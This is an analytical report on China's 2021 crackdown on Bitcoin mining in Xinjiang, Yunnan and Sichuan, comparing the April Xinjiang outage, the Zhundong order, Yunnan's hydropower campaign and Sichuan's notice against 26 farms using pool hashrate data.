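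A single very large coal-fired plant can supply a load of 2,000 megawatts. Scharnowski and Shi mention one in Wujiaqu, also in northern Xinjiang, with a capacity of 3,640 megawatts. They conclude that one large plant or several smaller ones could account for the whole loss. Producing 40 EH/s takes about 750,000 machines of the newer model or 1.4 million of the older one.

They also infer that Xinjiang's farms stood close together. The region had about 25 percent of the world's mining and the network lost 24 percent, so nearly all of the region's farms must have stopped. Tully goes further and places almost all the farms in Hutubi and three neighbouring counties that burned coal from the flooded mine.

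That inference is weak, because the inspections were not confined to Hutubi. The Block described them as ending "region by region". The Zhundong industrial park, which had some of the country's largest mining farms, is on the far side of Urumqi from Hutubi and has its own coal industry. Farms hundreds of kilometres apart could have lost power at the same time if inspectors visited all their power stations in the same week.

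It is also uncertain whether nearly all the farms stopped. Mustafa Yilham of the mining company Bixin assumed that Xinjiang had 80 percent of China's mining at the time and that 80 percent of that had shut down. On those assumptions, the outage hit 64 percent of Chinese mining, and China's share of the world total was at most 32 to 40 percent, below that month's Cambridge estimate of 46 percent. Both of Yilham's percentages are guesses, and any estimate of how complete the April outage was depends heavily on Xinjiang's share of mining, which nobody knew exactly.

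### The Zhundong order of 9 June

The flood in Hutubi may have helped cause the crackdown. According to an unnamed person quoted by Fortune, a preliminary government investigation found that the coal mine's operators had restarted it without permission to meet demand for electricity from cryptocurrency farms. If so, farms in Xinjiang contributed to the accident that cut off their power in April, and to the official concern about coal safety that preceded the directive of 21 May.

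On 9 June, Changji's development and reform commission ordered officials in the Zhundong Economic Technological Development Park to shut down all cryptocurrency mining there by 2 p.m. that day, according to a notice seen by The Block (*Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down after China's crackdown*, 2021). The park covers 15,500 square kilometres and contains coal-fired power plants and factories as well as mining farms.

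The commission cited the State Council meeting in May as the reason for the order. It based the order legally on the NDRC's Measures for the Energy Conservation Examination of Fixed-Asset Investment Projects. These rules require companies to have officials review a large project's energy use before they build it. Officials can stop a project that skipped the review until its owner corrects the violation. Many farms had presented themselves as data centres or had never applied for approval, so they were probably already breaking the rules, and the commission did not need a new law against mining.

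This legal basis may explain the wording of the notice. According to a Twitter post by the Chinese news site 8BTC, which ForkLog reproduced, the commission told the park's management committee to suspend mining companies' production "for rectification". Formally, the farms were to stop while they corrected a fault, whereas Inner Mongolia and Qinghai had ordered theirs to close permanently. This distinction helped owners little in practice, because the commission was acting on a directive to combat mining altogether and had little reason to approve a farm's energy use afterwards.

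The management committee had to carry out the order. Such a committee runs a Chinese development zone much as a local government would, and deals directly with the companies there, including the power plants. Ten days later, The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge on Sichuan shutdown* (2021) reported that the Xinjiang government had directed power plants in the zone to close the farms. The two reports name different senders and recipients of the order, but they are compatible if the committee passed the commission's instruction on to the plants.

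Neither report describes how the farms were disconnected. Staff at the power plants may have cut the supply, or farm owners may have switched off their machines when the park's managers told them to. Many of the farms were close to the plants that supplied them, so a manager could have enforced the order by telephone.

### How much stopped on 9 June

At 11:10 UTC, a little over five hours after the deadline, the hash rates of the large Chinese pools AntPool, F2Pool, Poolin and BTC.com were 11 to 30 percent lower than 24 hours earlier, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools experience sharp hash rate drop* (2021). Pools run by the exchanges Huobi and Binance had lost more than 10 percent. Slushpool and Foundry USA, the two main pools outside China, held steady.

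The foreign pools held steady, so a worldwide cause, such as a fall in Bitcoin's price, is unlikely. A pool calculates its members' computing power from the work they send in, so luck affects these figures less than it affects estimates from block times. But a pool's members are spread over many provinces and the comparison covers a full day, so some of the machines may have stopped outside Zhundong or before the notice.

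The Block later reported that farms in Xinjiang with a combined capacity of 1,900 megawatts had shut down, but named no source for the figure. It is close to the 2,000 megawatts that Scharnowski and Shi calculated for April, which would make sense if mostly the same farms lost power both times.

However, the hashrate fell by less than a loss of 1.9 gigawatts would imply. At 20 trillion guesses per second per kilowatt, that much power would have supported 38 EH/s, a quarter of the network's 150 EH/s before the order. By 18 June the seven-day average had fallen to about 127 EH/s. That loss of 23 EH/s corresponds to 1.15 gigawatts, and it includes hashrate from any farms that closed in Qinghai and elsewhere, so Zhundong may have contributed less.

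The 1.9 gigawatts may be the sites' capacity rather than their actual power use. The yearly move of machines to Sichuan was due, so some buildings were probably half empty. New machines starting up in other countries would also have hidden part of the loss. It seems safest to treat 1.9 gigawatts as an upper limit on what the June shutdown switched off.

### The rest of Xinjiang

The notice covered a single park in one prefecture, but press reports soon treated it as a decision by the whole region. On 11 June Han wrote that Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia had already taken steps similar to Qinghai's. Later that month the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down* cited a report in the state-run Global Times that Xinjiang had announced rules curbing mining. Neither account gives the date or text of a region-wide order, and both may refer to the Changji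 notice.

Farms elsewhere in the region probably stopped within weeks. George and colleagues note that recorded mining in China fell to zero in July, which would include all of Xinjiang. But the record comes from mining pools, so it can't reveal a farm whose owner disguised its location. It also can't show whether farms outside Zhundong closed on 9 June with those inside it, were ordered to close later in the month, or closed because their owners expected an order.

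### The outage and the order compared

The table sets the April outage beside the June order. The June figures for the whole network include closures outside Xinjiang.

| | April outage | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | Safety inspections at coal-fired power stations | Notice from Changji's development and reform commission |
| Area | Most or all of Xinjiang's farms | Zhundong park; timing elsewhere in Xinjiang unclear |
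| Warning | About a day | A few hours |
| One-day fall at large Chinese pools | 10% to 35% | 11% to 30% |
| Fall in the network's weekly average | 40 EH/s (24%) | 23 EH/s (15%) |
| Duration | About a week | No restart reported that summer |

*Bitcoin Mining Hash Rate Drops As Blackouts Instituted In China*, by Adejumo, reports one-day falls in individual pools' computing power in April, from 18.9 percent at BTC.com to 33 percent at Poolin. In June the largest Chinese pools lost computing power at about the same rate. The June order, which gave owners only hours to comply, therefore cut mining roughly as fast as the accidental outage had.

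The warning time in the table covers only the notice. Farm owners had known since 21 May that the central government wanted to stop mining, and some had begun looking for sites abroad. They had no such signal before the April outage. The earlier warning could have made the June fall look smaller, because any machines that had already left Xinjiang were not there to be shut down on 9 June.

Seasonal migration also makes the June figures harder to interpret. Stinner and Tyrell found that the global hashrate fell by 32 percent in October 2020, when quarantine rules in Xinjiang prevented owners from moving their machines north from Sichuan on time. Machines in transit can therefore reduce the hashrate as much as a power cut. In June 2021 trucks were carrying machines in the opposite direction, so some of the computing power missing from the network that month may have been in transit.

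The outcomes differed most in how long they lasted. In April the owners knew that the inspections would end, so they left their machines in place and restarted them when the power returned. The June shutdown had no end date, but according to Coinlive, farms were operating in Changji again by December 2025, when the authorities cut their power once more.

### Can a government order stop mining at once?

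Scharnowski and Shi wanted to measure how a loss of computing power affects fees and prices, so they needed an event that started at a known time and reached all the farms at once. They chose the April outage partly because they doubted that a government ban would work this way. Restrictions, they argue, are "unlikely to immediately and effectively shut down all local mining operations". They expected a ban to take effect slowly and unevenly, with some owners complying early and others ignoring it.

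Inner Mongolia bears them out. Farms there closed over several months, and nobody could point to a day on which mining stopped.

Zhundong is evidence that orders can work immediately. Computing power at Chinese pools had dropped sharply within hours of the deadline, by about as much as in April. No inspector's report or electricity record from the park is public, so it is unclear whether the order stopped all mining there. A few farms could have kept running without showing up in the pools' figures. The date of the shutdown for Xinjiang as a whole is also uncertain. Given these uncertainties, Scharnowski and Shi were right to prefer April for their purpose.

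The paper's contrast between an accident and a government restriction is not entirely clear, because officials ordered the inspections that preceded the April outage. Another example in the paper's conclusion is the roughly 15 percent fall in the global hashrate in January 2022, when Kazakhstan's government shut down the internet during protests. Neither government was trying to stop mining, but both did so immediately by interrupting a service the farms needed.

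An instruction to a power station can take effect in minutes, while a ban addressed to farm owners depends on how quickly they choose to obey it. The Changji commission was unusually well placed to give such an instruction because the farms in Zhundong were large, stood in a single park under one management committee, and ran on electricity from coal-fired plants in the same park.

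## Yunnan: cutting off farms supplied directly by hydropower stations

Yunnan did not ban cryptocurrency mining in June 2021, though it often appears in lists of provinces that did. Its energy bureau began a campaign against mining farms that used electricity without authorisation, and aimed to finish by the end of June. Many of these farms bought their power directly from small hydropower stations scattered across the mountains. Officials had to find hundreds of stations, compared with a single industrial park in Changji, and the work took until September.

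Yunnan had 8.72 percent of Chinese Bitcoin mining in April 2021, according to Cambridge data that ForkLog cites, or about 4 percent of the world total. Its share would normally have risen over the next few months, as owners brought machines south for the wet season.

### The false report of a ban

On Friday 11 June, someone in the mining industry told Forkast that their company was about to close its Yunnan farms because of a government notice. Forkast reported that the province was set to ban mining, citing a screenshot of a document that seemed to come from the Yunnan Energy Bureau. According to Forkast's *Is the southwestern Chinese province of Yunnan preparing to ban cryptocurrency mining?*, the Shanghai news site The Paper published a similar story that cited an unnamed mining company. CoinDesk repeated Forkast's story.

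Within hours the blogger Colin Wu wrote that the document was false and that some farms in Yunnan were still running. CoinDesk had also named the mining company BTC.TOP as a source, but BTC.TOP's founder, Jiang Zhuoer, denied that the company had said Yunnan was banning mining and could not verify the screenshot, according to CoinDesk's *China's Yunnan Province Did Not Order Miners to Shut Down, Despite Reports*. By 18:15 UTC that day CoinDesk had changed its headline and added a note that the source "appears to have been a counterfeit" (CoinDesk, *Corrected*, 2021). Forkast also revised its story. Both outlets doubted the screenshot because its layout did not match genuine government documents, according to The Block's *Here's what Yunnan is actually doing with bitcoin mining*.

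The bureau had issued a notice about mining. On Saturday 12 June it told China Star Market, a state-owned business outlet, that it was requiring local energy departments to inspect every mining farm by the end of the month. The Block found that this matched the substance of the screenshot. On Tuesday 15 June the bureau confirmed the notice to Forkast by phone.

Nobody has established who made the screenshot or whether they copied a real document. The main error in the first reports was calling the notice a ban, since neither the screenshot nor China Star Market's report mentioned one. The corrections were also misleading, because readers could conclude from them that Yunnan had ordered nothing.

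### What the Energy Bureau ordered

Under the notice, anyone who mined with unauthorised electricity or evaded electricity bills was to lose power immediately. A farm whose use of power created a safety risk had to stop and correct the fault. The China Securities Journal reported these details on 12 June, and Deng's *China's bitcoin crackdown* and Forkast's *Chinese province of Yunnan puts crypto mining under the microscope* both summarise its report.

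A farm that had an approved supply, paid its bills and used safe wiring could therefore stay open for the time being. CoinDesk's *Chinese Province Cracks Down on Unauthorized (Not All) Bitcoin Mining* (2021) contrasted this with the bans in Inner Mongolia and Qinghai, and said it was unclear how many farms would count as illegal. An anonymous source at the bureau had told the state-owned Securities Times that Yunnan might close all its farms later.

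Immediate disconnection was harsher than the usual treatment of customers who owe money. Yunnan's 2004 regulations on electricity supply and use let a grid company cut off a business customer once a bill is 15 days overdue, but only after seven days' notice and a second warning 30 minutes beforehand. The company can disconnect customers immediately only if they endanger the supply or disrupt its normal operation. The bureau may have had electricity theft in mind, or it may have wanted officials to skip the usual steps.

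The grid company could not cut power to a farm connected only to a hydropower station. Such a farm would keep running until the station's owner agreed to disconnect it or officials went there and forced the owner to do so.

### How direct supply worked

A small hydropower station costs little more to run at full output than at half, because the water is free. When the grid company would not take all of a station's wet-season power, the owner could run a cable to a nearby shed of mining machines, sometimes on the station's own land, and sell the surplus there.

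Even when the grid company would buy its electricity, a station could earn more by selling privately. Suppose the grid company pays the station 0.15 yuan per kilowatt-hour and charges businesses 0.35 yuan. If the station sells to a mine at 0.25 yuan, each side gains 0.10 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A one-megawatt farm uses 24,000 kilowatt-hours a day, so each side gains 2,400 yuan daily. The grid company loses its margin of 0.20 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which has to cover the cost of its lines, and the government loses any taxes and surcharges it would have collected on the sale.

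The Yunnan Energy Bureau's *2025云南省年电力需求响应方案（征求意见稿）*, a draft plan for reducing peak demand, lists Yunnan Power Grid (a China Southern subsidiary) and some local suppliers as the province's grid companies. State Grid does not run Yunnan's network, though news reports often name it as the company that lost out.

Many stations needed the income from mining. In July 2021 the business news service Yicai Global found owners of small hydropower stations, mostly in Sichuan, Yunnan and Guangxi, advertising them for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace. Borak, writing in the South China Morning Post, linked a rise in such advertisements to the loss of mining customers. Yicai Global blamed the difficulty of breaking even and pressure from environmental regulators, but also described mining as an important source of income. Both explanations can be true, since a station that barely covered its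 costs while supplying a mine would probably lose money without one.

Some of the stations that sold to miners were also connected to the grid. In Danba, a county in Sichuan, six of the nine small generators on the grid were powering mines in 2017, according to Caixin Global's *Electric Company in Sichuan Denies Ban on Bitcoin Mining* (2017). They had agreed to serve local residents first, and the county was short of power that winter. Direct supply to mines could therefore take electricity from other customers as well as use up a surplus.

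### Why it was a grey area

The Block calls direct supply a common but "grey area" practice. Much of it looks illegal because the Electric Power Law of the People's Republic of China allows only one supplier in each service area and requires that supplier to have a permit. The State Council's *Regulations on Electric Power Supply and Consumption (Revised in 2016)* contain the same rule. A power station without a permit that sells to a nearby business is competing with the licensed grid company.

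The law lets officials confiscate the income from unauthorised sales and add a fine of up to five times that amount. A station owner who sold 1 million yuan of electricity to a mine could lose that income and pay another 5 million. At the maximum fine, such sales are worth the risk only if officials catch fewer than one seller in six. The mines were common, so owners evidently thought they were unlikely to be caught or would be punished lightly.

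The law also gives investors control over power plants that supply their own needs and are not connected to a grid. The owner of an off-grid station who mined bitcoin, or held a share in the mine next door, could have argued that the station was using its own electricity rather than selling it. It is unclear whether any owner tried this defence or whether officials would have accepted it.

Officials had also sent mixed signals. In April 2020 Yunnan's grid company demanded an end to unauthorised direct supply, according to CoinGeek. That June, officials ordered 64 unauthorised farms to close, including seven still under construction, citing tax evasion and unsafe connections to hydropower stations. On 30 November power stations in the city of Baoshan were ordered to stop supplying some miners. Wu, who reported the June and November orders, thought the Baoshan order had more to do with economic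 interests than political pressure, and said local power companies often changed their attitude to mining.

Yet the provincial government also published a plan to support "blockchain computing platforms". According to The Block's *Chinese hydropower hub reveals 'blockchain computing' plan*, this might be a first step towards approved mining parks. Officials had visited mining farms beforehand to study the farms' contribution to the local economy. A station owner could reasonably have expected the 2021 campaign to pass like the earlier ones.

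### Drought, smelters and Guangdong

By 2021 Yunnan had less electricity to spare. Because of a long drought, hydropower supply in April was 11 percent lower than in April 2019, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited in *China is rationing hydropower—and Bitcoin mines are getting cut off* (Barrett, 2021). Demand was also rising. The province had eight aluminium smelters, up from three in 2019, and they used 18 percent of its power output. The energy authority limited electricity use from 10 to 31 May.

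The Chinese study *"十四五"云南电力短缺的影响、原因及对策* describes how Yunnan went from wasting hydropower to regular shortages and three consecutive years of rationing. It treats dry weather as the trigger and the rapid growth of aluminium smelting as a deeper cause.

The shortage also affected Guangdong, a manufacturing province on the south coast that gets about 30 percent of its electricity from Yunnan's dams. Guangdong began rationing power to factories in May. According to some accounts, it complained about low deliveries from Yunnan, and this led to the campaign against mining. The complaint is unconfirmed. Barrett describes the shortages in both provinces but does not mention a complaint, and the June reports on the bureau's notice don't either.

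Closing the mines would have helped Guangdong only where a station was connected to the grid and the lines had room for its output. The central government's directive of 21 May is a simpler explanation for the timing, because Yunnan had already been short of power for some time and had tolerated many of the mines. Yushi Chen, a digital finance researcher, told Forkast that shortages might have contributed but that the campaign essentially followed the directive.

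### From the June deadline to 246 stations

Direct supply could end within days once officials had identified a hydropower station and its owner chose to obey. On Monday 14 June, three days after the first reports, a mine owner told Forkast that their operations in Yunnan had shut down because the station supplying them had received the notice.

In August the government of Yingjiang, a county on the border with Myanmar, ordered its hydropower stations to stop supplying mines and to remove the machines from their premises. It set a deadline of 24 August, almost eight weeks after the campaign should have ended. According to BeInCrypto's *Yunnan Province Cuts Off Hydropower to Illegal Crypto Mining*, the county told its townships to notify every station in their area. Stations also had to dismantle the buildings that housed the machines, or officials would do it by force. The stations had to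 report on their compliance by 25 August, according to ForkLog.

Demolishing a mine made it harder to restart. A station owner who only switched off the power could switch it back on after the inspectors left, and no grid company's meter would record the sale. Rebuilding the mine would take longer, and a passing official could see the work.

By the end of September, the provincial authority had identified 246 small and midsize hydropower stations and ordered them to stop supplying miners. It later published the figure on Weibo, and Forkast's *China's Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining* reported its claim to have eliminated the illegal supply. No public inspection record shows when each station complied or whether some resumed supplying miners.

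The authority said the closures could save about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average of about 230 megawatts over a full year, or a little under one megawatt per station. If the mines ran only in the six-month wet season, they would have drawn about 450 megawatts while operating.

At the rate used earlier for Xinjiang, 20 trillion guesses per second per kilowatt, 230 megawatts supports about 4.6 EH/s. Yunnan's 4 percent share of a 150 EH/s network would be 6 EH/s, so the 246 stations may have powered most of the province's mining, although both figures are rough and the province's share changed with the seasons. The saving was also smaller in practice than on paper, because some of this electricity came from water that would otherwise have gone unused.

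The authority took about 110 days to find and instruct the stations, from the reports of 12 June to the end of September. That is the time it needed to reach the last stations it found. Some mines must have closed much earlier, so the figure doesn't show how long a typical mine kept running. The delay also made money for the owners, because it covered most of the wet season, when the stations had the most surplus electricity to sell.

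### When the campaign became a ban

Farms that lost their direct supply could in principle have applied to the grid company for a connection. In *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining—sort of*, Barrett (2021) pointed out that this would raise their costs and make a later ban easier to enforce, because the authorities could cut them off through the grid.

Yunnan does not appear to have issued a full ban of its own. The first documented ban that clearly covered the whole province came on 24 September 2021, when, according to Forkast, the NDRC and ten other authorities announced that they would eliminate cryptocurrency mining throughout China. After that, a farm in Yunnan could no longer defend itself by showing that its power supply was approved and its bills were paid.

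## Sichuan: 26 named projects and a two-day deadline

Sichuan officials started with a list of suspected mining farms, while officials in neighbouring Yunnan spent months looking for them. On Friday 18 June 2021, two provincial agencies told local governments and power companies to close 26 suspected farms by Sunday. CoinDesk obtained the notice and published a full English translation, which makes it the best documented of the five provinces' orders.

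Sichuan had more mining in June than in most months, because trucks had been bringing machines from Xinjiang for the wet season since at least early May. Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) puts the province's share of Chinese mining at 10 percent in April 2020. This is probably a mistake, since Barrett gives 10 percent as Sichuan's share of the world total. April is also before the rainy season, which raised Sichuan's share of Chinese mining above 60 percent in 2020.

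### Why miners expected to be spared

Miners were hopeful partly because Sichuan had surplus hydropower in summer. The amount wasted grew from 7.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2012 to 14.2 billion in 2016, according to government figures in The Block's *Sichuan hosts seminar to gauge potential bitcoin mining ban's impact* (2021). The 2016 amount is more than twice what Inner Mongolia expected to save by closing 45 mining farms. In the 2020 wet season, some Sichuan power sold for as little as $10 per megawatt-hour, according to TechNode's *Markets not floods will drown bitcoin miners* (2020).

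In July 2019 the provincial government decided to set up industrial parks, called hydropower consumption demonstration zones, for companies that could use surplus hydropower. Mining farms could apply. Approved farms registered with the government and paid a premium to the local authorities and State Grid, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*. In return they got a legal site and a steady supply from the grid. The province also hoped the parks would lead fewer farms to buy power directly from hydropower stations.

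Local governments mostly avoided the word "mining". In April 2020 the city of Ya'an invited "blockchain" companies to build near power stations that had surplus electricity and a connection to State Grid. According to CoinDesk's *Chinese City Known for Bitcoin Mining Seeks Blockchain Firms* (2020), companies that bought power privately were to correct this in due time. The same month Ganzi, a Tibetan prefecture in the west of the province, published a list of companies admitted to its park, including two mining projects. In May 2020 Sichuan's finance authority asked prefectures to withdraw from mining, TechNode reported, but several mining farms won places in the parks a month later.

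By 2021 some owners were on good terms with the government. Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) profiles one of them under the pseudonym Liu Weimin. Liu had more than ten farms in Sichuan, and industry insiders estimated that they used an eighth of the electricity that went into mining there. He was often a guest at government events, where officials praised his business as a model energy consumer that had helped lift local people out of poverty. Feng and Borak report in *Bitcoin dreams dry up in China* that nine of the 26 farms in the June notice had once received similar praise.

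The surplus was less dependable in 2021 because the rains came late and hot weather raised demand. On 16 May, State Grid's branch in Aba, another mountainous prefecture, told every company in the parks there to use less power. The Block's *Bitcoin hash rate drops as Sichuan miners face short-term power cap* (2021) linked this limit to a fall of nearly 20 percent in Bitcoin's hashrate within a week, although some machines were also being moved from Xinjiang at the time.

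Barrett argues that scarcity explains the ban. Other provinces wanted more hydropower, and a line from Sichuan's Xiangjiaba dam can carry enough to meet 40 percent of Shanghai's needs, so Sichuan no longer had to find customers in the mountains. This may explain why Sichuan could do without the miners, but it explains less well why the province closed them in mid-June, just as the rivers were rising. Jiang Zhuoer of BTC.TOP pointed out in the South China Morning Post's *Sichuan takes lenient stance on bitcoin mining amid national crackdown* that power generation triples in the high-water months, while electricity use for air conditioning rises by only 30 percent.

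### What officials asked the power companies

On 25 May, four days after the directive, the Sichuan office of China's energy regulator, the National Energy Administration, called a seminar in Chengdu for 2 June. It invited State Grid's Sichuan branch, the state-owned Sichuan Energy Investment Group and the province's electricity exchange. According to The Block, which saw the notice, the regulator wanted to know how much mining each of them supplied with power and how far a shutdown would disrupt the plan for using that summer's surplus electricity.

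Inner Mongolia published its eight draft measures on the same day, while Sichuan's regulators were still asking what a ban would cost. Miners followed the seminar closely. Many had come to Sichuan that spring expecting cheap power, and one said in Sixth Tone's *After Inner Mongolia Bitcoin Ban, Sichuan Mulls Mining Shutdown* (2021) that this could be the last wet season with favourable policies.

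The seminar produced no public decision. Participants also discussed local people's incomes and the power companies' revenue, according to ForkLog's *Sichuan authorities meet local miners in a positive mood*. TechNode's *Sichuan crypto mining safe from regulation in the short term* (2021) gives a less optimistic account from two people who knew participants. They said regulators had told mining companies to add no machines and to plan to leave after September. One of them said officials wanted to avoid a sudden shock to the local economy.

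The September date is second-hand and no official confirmed it, but it was the best information farm owners had. It would have let them run through the months when power was cheapest. According to Si in *Powerless*, they also lobbied for more time in the two weeks before the final order, citing jobs and clean electricity and offering to pay more tax.

### The notice of 18 June, clause by clause

Sichuan's development and reform commission and the Sichuan Energy Bureau issued the notice together. Both were provincial agencies, although Barrett attributes the notice to the national commission, the NDRC, and CoinDesk's translation also uses that abbreviation. They addressed it to local governments, State Grid's Sichuan branch, Sichuan Energy Investment Group, and the other power companies in Sichuan owned by the central or provincial government.

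As authority for the order, the agencies cited the 73rd routine meeting of the provincial government and the Financial Stability Committee's demand, at its 51st meeting, for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. They did not mention energy targets, coal or carbon. Shen and John (2021), in *China's cryptocurrency-mining crackdown spreads to Sichuan*, inferred that Beijing's objection to mining went beyond coal-powered farms. A miner quoted in Pandaily's *China’s Bitcoin Miners Stumble amid Crypto Crackdown* thought in hindsight that Inner Mongolia's measures had been a warning, because they mentioned financial fraud, which is unrelated to a farm's power source.

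The notice has four clauses.

**Clause 1** covers the 26 companies that State Grid's Sichuan branch had already inspected and reported as possible miners. Local governments, with help from State Grid and Sichuan Energy Investment Group, had to screen these companies and shut them down by 20 June. According to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021), companies were to be closed only if they were confirmed to be mining. A genuine data centre on the list would have had two days to show that it was not mining.

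Clause 1 also required the commission to monitor electricity use and report on the shutdown every day. A farm's consumption drops almost to zero when its machines stop, so officials in Chengdu could check a remote site without sending anyone there.

**Clause 2** required power companies to investigate their customers, immediately cut off any mining project they found, and report the results before 25 June. They had to enforce the order "without any discount". The clause applied to state-owned power stations as well as the grid company, so a state-owned station that sold electricity directly to a mining farm also had to stop.

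Clause 3 required local governments to search their territory at once, close any mining project they found, and report before 25 June. It also barred them from approving new projects.

Clause 4 made local governments responsible for the whole campaign. If a mining farm kept running, its county or prefecture would have to answer for it, even though a power company controlled the electricity supply. The agencies also told local governments to maintain social stability, presumably because people would lose money and work when the farms closed.

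The notice relies entirely on finding mining farms and cutting their power. Unlike Inner Mongolia's draft, it contains no fines, blacklist or threat of prosecution for miners. It gives no date for the provincial government's 73rd meeting, so it is unclear from the notice when the province gave up the idea of waiting until September.

### How State Grid could name the farms

State Grid could draw up the list before the order because most of the 26 companies were its customers. According to The Block, most had permission to operate in the hydropower parks. To get that permission, they had registered with the government and agreed to take power from the grid. State Grid therefore had each farm's name, address, contract and meter readings.

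Sichuan's grid operator was already using such records to plan. In June 2020, TechNode reported, it predicted that mining's electricity consumption would double within a year as more farms joined the parks, which required an estimate of how much the farms were already using. State Grid could also reach its customers in the parks quickly, since its Aba branch imposed the limit of 16 May 2021 on all of them with one notice.

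The regulator's summons then gave the power companies a reason to separate miners from other customers. They had eight days to prepare figures for the seminar, and the notice came 16 days after the seminar. By then, State Grid's provincial unit had identified the 26 suspected projects, according to Forkast's *Chinese crypto mining ban coming to Sichuan*. The two-day deadline therefore covered only the last stage of the work, after months of registration and at least three weeks of official inquiries.

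It is unclear how much State Grid relied on meter readings and how much on park registrations. Most of the 26 called themselves technology or big-data companies, but their steady power use could have identified them as mines. The Block, however, suggests that these farms were targeted first because they were registered. If so, owners who had followed the province's rules lost power before those who had not.

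The list covered 15 counties in Aba, Ganzi, Liangshan, Ya'an and Panzhihua. Most of the projects started between 2018 and 2021, according to Caixin. Global Times' *China to shut down over 90% of its Bitcoin mining capacity* (2021) names two of the companies, Heishui Kedi Big Data Tech and Kangding Guorong Tech.

### From Thursday night to Sunday morning

The first closures came a day before the provincial notice. On Thursday 17 June, officials in Ya'an, including some from the city's energy and technology bureaus, met and decided to act against mining. Local farms were told to switch off at 10 that night for "self-inspection" and were not told when they could restart, according to Chinese media reports collected in CoinDesk's *City in China's Sichuan Province Orders Crypto Miners to Shut Down* (2021). CoinDesk could not verify the reports, and The Block found the network's hashrate steady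 on Friday, so either Ya'an's farms were a small part of the total or many of them kept running.

Copies of the provincial notice spread on WeChat on Friday. The Sichuan Energy Bureau told Caixin that it was still checking whether the documents were genuine, and a week earlier a screenshot of doubtful origin had misled reporters about Yunnan. But CoinDesk, The Block and the South China Morning Post (Ye and Feng, *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies*) each verified the Sichuan notice, and their descriptions of it agree.

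Caixin followed the closure of one of the 26 farms, a two-storey building in Heishui, a county in Aba about 300 kilometres from Chengdu. Liu Weimin had built it after making a deal with a state-owned hydropower plant. At its peak, the farm had 80 employees, 2,000 large fans and 80,000 mining machines. Its manager, whom Caixin calls Ye Lang, had mortgaged an apartment and borrowed from relatives to enter the business. The farm shut down at 9 p.m. on Saturday 19 June.

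If the farm's machines resembled the two Bitmain models used earlier to estimate Xinjiang's load, then at its peak it drew about 130 to 170 megawatts and supplied 2.3 to 4.3 EH/s, or roughly 2 to 3 percent of the network. The other farms on the list must have been much smaller on average, because 26 farms of this size would have produced between 60 and 110 EH/s, when the entire network was running at about 127 EH/s.

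Liu's *Hashrates of Chinese Bitcoin Mining Pools plummeted Due To Regulatory Crackdowns* repeats a claim that every mining machine in Sichuan lost power at 0:00 on 20 June. China Daily also places the shutdown in the early hours of that Sunday. According to Si, the authorities were to monitor power use in real time from midnight, which may be why farms such as the one in Heishui stopped a few hours earlier.

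The claim that every machine stopped at once is doubtful. Global Times wrote on Sunday afternoon only that "many" farms had closed. Si warns that a popular video of machines going dark may be fake. Some writers also noted that no miner found a block between 23:40 and 00:48 that night, and took this as a sign of the cutoff. But when blocks average ten minutes apart, a 68-minute gap occurs by chance about once every six days, and it is more likely when some machines are already off.

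It is also uncertain who switched off the farms. The notice required power companies to disconnect miners, but Caixin's account of Heishui suggests that staff shut down the equipment themselves. Owners had little to gain by waiting for the grid company when the deadline was hours away and the commission was watching the meters. An orderly shutdown also gave staff time to pack. A photograph in Caixin's *China Says Goodbye to Crypto Mining* (2021) shows villagers loading machines onto a truck on Monday 21 June. On 2 May, villagers in Heishui had earned 100 to 200 yuan a day carrying machines that had come from Xinjiang into the farms.

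Officials also checked in person. A former miner told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Hong Kong Free Press, that working groups had visited to make sure operations had stopped and the machines were gone.

### The pool data of 19 June

Mining pools' figures show that their computing power fell even before midnight. The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021) compared data from 12:15 UTC on 19 June with figures from 24 hours earlier.

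| Pool | Change in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Antpool, BTC.com, Poolin | Down 10% to 22% |
| F2Pool, ViaBTC | Down less than 5% |
| 1THash | Down 46% |

The figure for 1THash stands out because the pool belonged to Valarhash, a mining company based in Sichuan, whereas the larger pools had members in many places. The pool had about 1 EH/s left, so its one-day loss was small in absolute terms, at a little under 1 EH/s. It had already shrunk from more than 10 EH/s around 2019.

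The Block put the whole network's one-day average computing power at 111 EH/s, down from a seven-day average of 127 EH/s before the notice. The drop of 16 EH/s, or 13 percent, corresponds to 800 megawatts at the efficiency assumed for Xinjiang's machines. One-day estimates are imprecise, so the network figure alone would be weak evidence of a shutdown. But almost all of the 15 largest pools lost computing power at the same time, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

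Sichuan is eight hours ahead of UTC, so The Block's data are from 8:15 p.m. local time on Saturday. The Heishui farm was still running then, and the reported midnight cutoff was almost four hours away. The figures therefore cover only the farms that stopped early and understate the effect of the order.

Later figures also show a decline, but less clearly. Liu reported 24-hour falls of 37 percent at Huobi's pool, 26 percent at Binance's, 22 percent at AntPool and 8 percent at Poolin. Liu also put the network's average hashrate at 126.83 EH/s, which is higher than The Block's 111, probably because it was averaged over several days, including some before the notice. The network did not reach its low point until late June.

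### Why press reports give two deadlines

The Sichuan notice set two deadlines. The 26 companies had to close by Sunday 20 June, and power companies and local governments had to report the results of their searches before Friday 25 June. Some reports give the first date as the deadline and others give the second.

Caixin's report of 19 June merges the two deadlines, giving 25 June for both completing inspections and cutting power. The Chinese news site BlockBeats reported on 17 June, before the provincial notice came out, that farms in Ya'an had to close before 25 June. Caixin's July profile of the Heishui farm says that the authorities ordered all of the province's farms to shut before 20 June. But the notice sets no closing date for farms outside the list, which officials had to shut down as soon as they found them.

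### Farms outside the list

Sichuan had many more than 26 mining farms. The Block reported that a significant number of smaller farms still bought electricity directly from small power stations, without State Grid's oversight, and it expected the order to be less effective against them.

The wording of the notice supports this. It required power companies owned by the central or provincial government to check their customers and disconnect miners. It was not addressed to the owners of small private stations, so only searches by local governments could reach them. Those governments faced the same task as Yunnan's.

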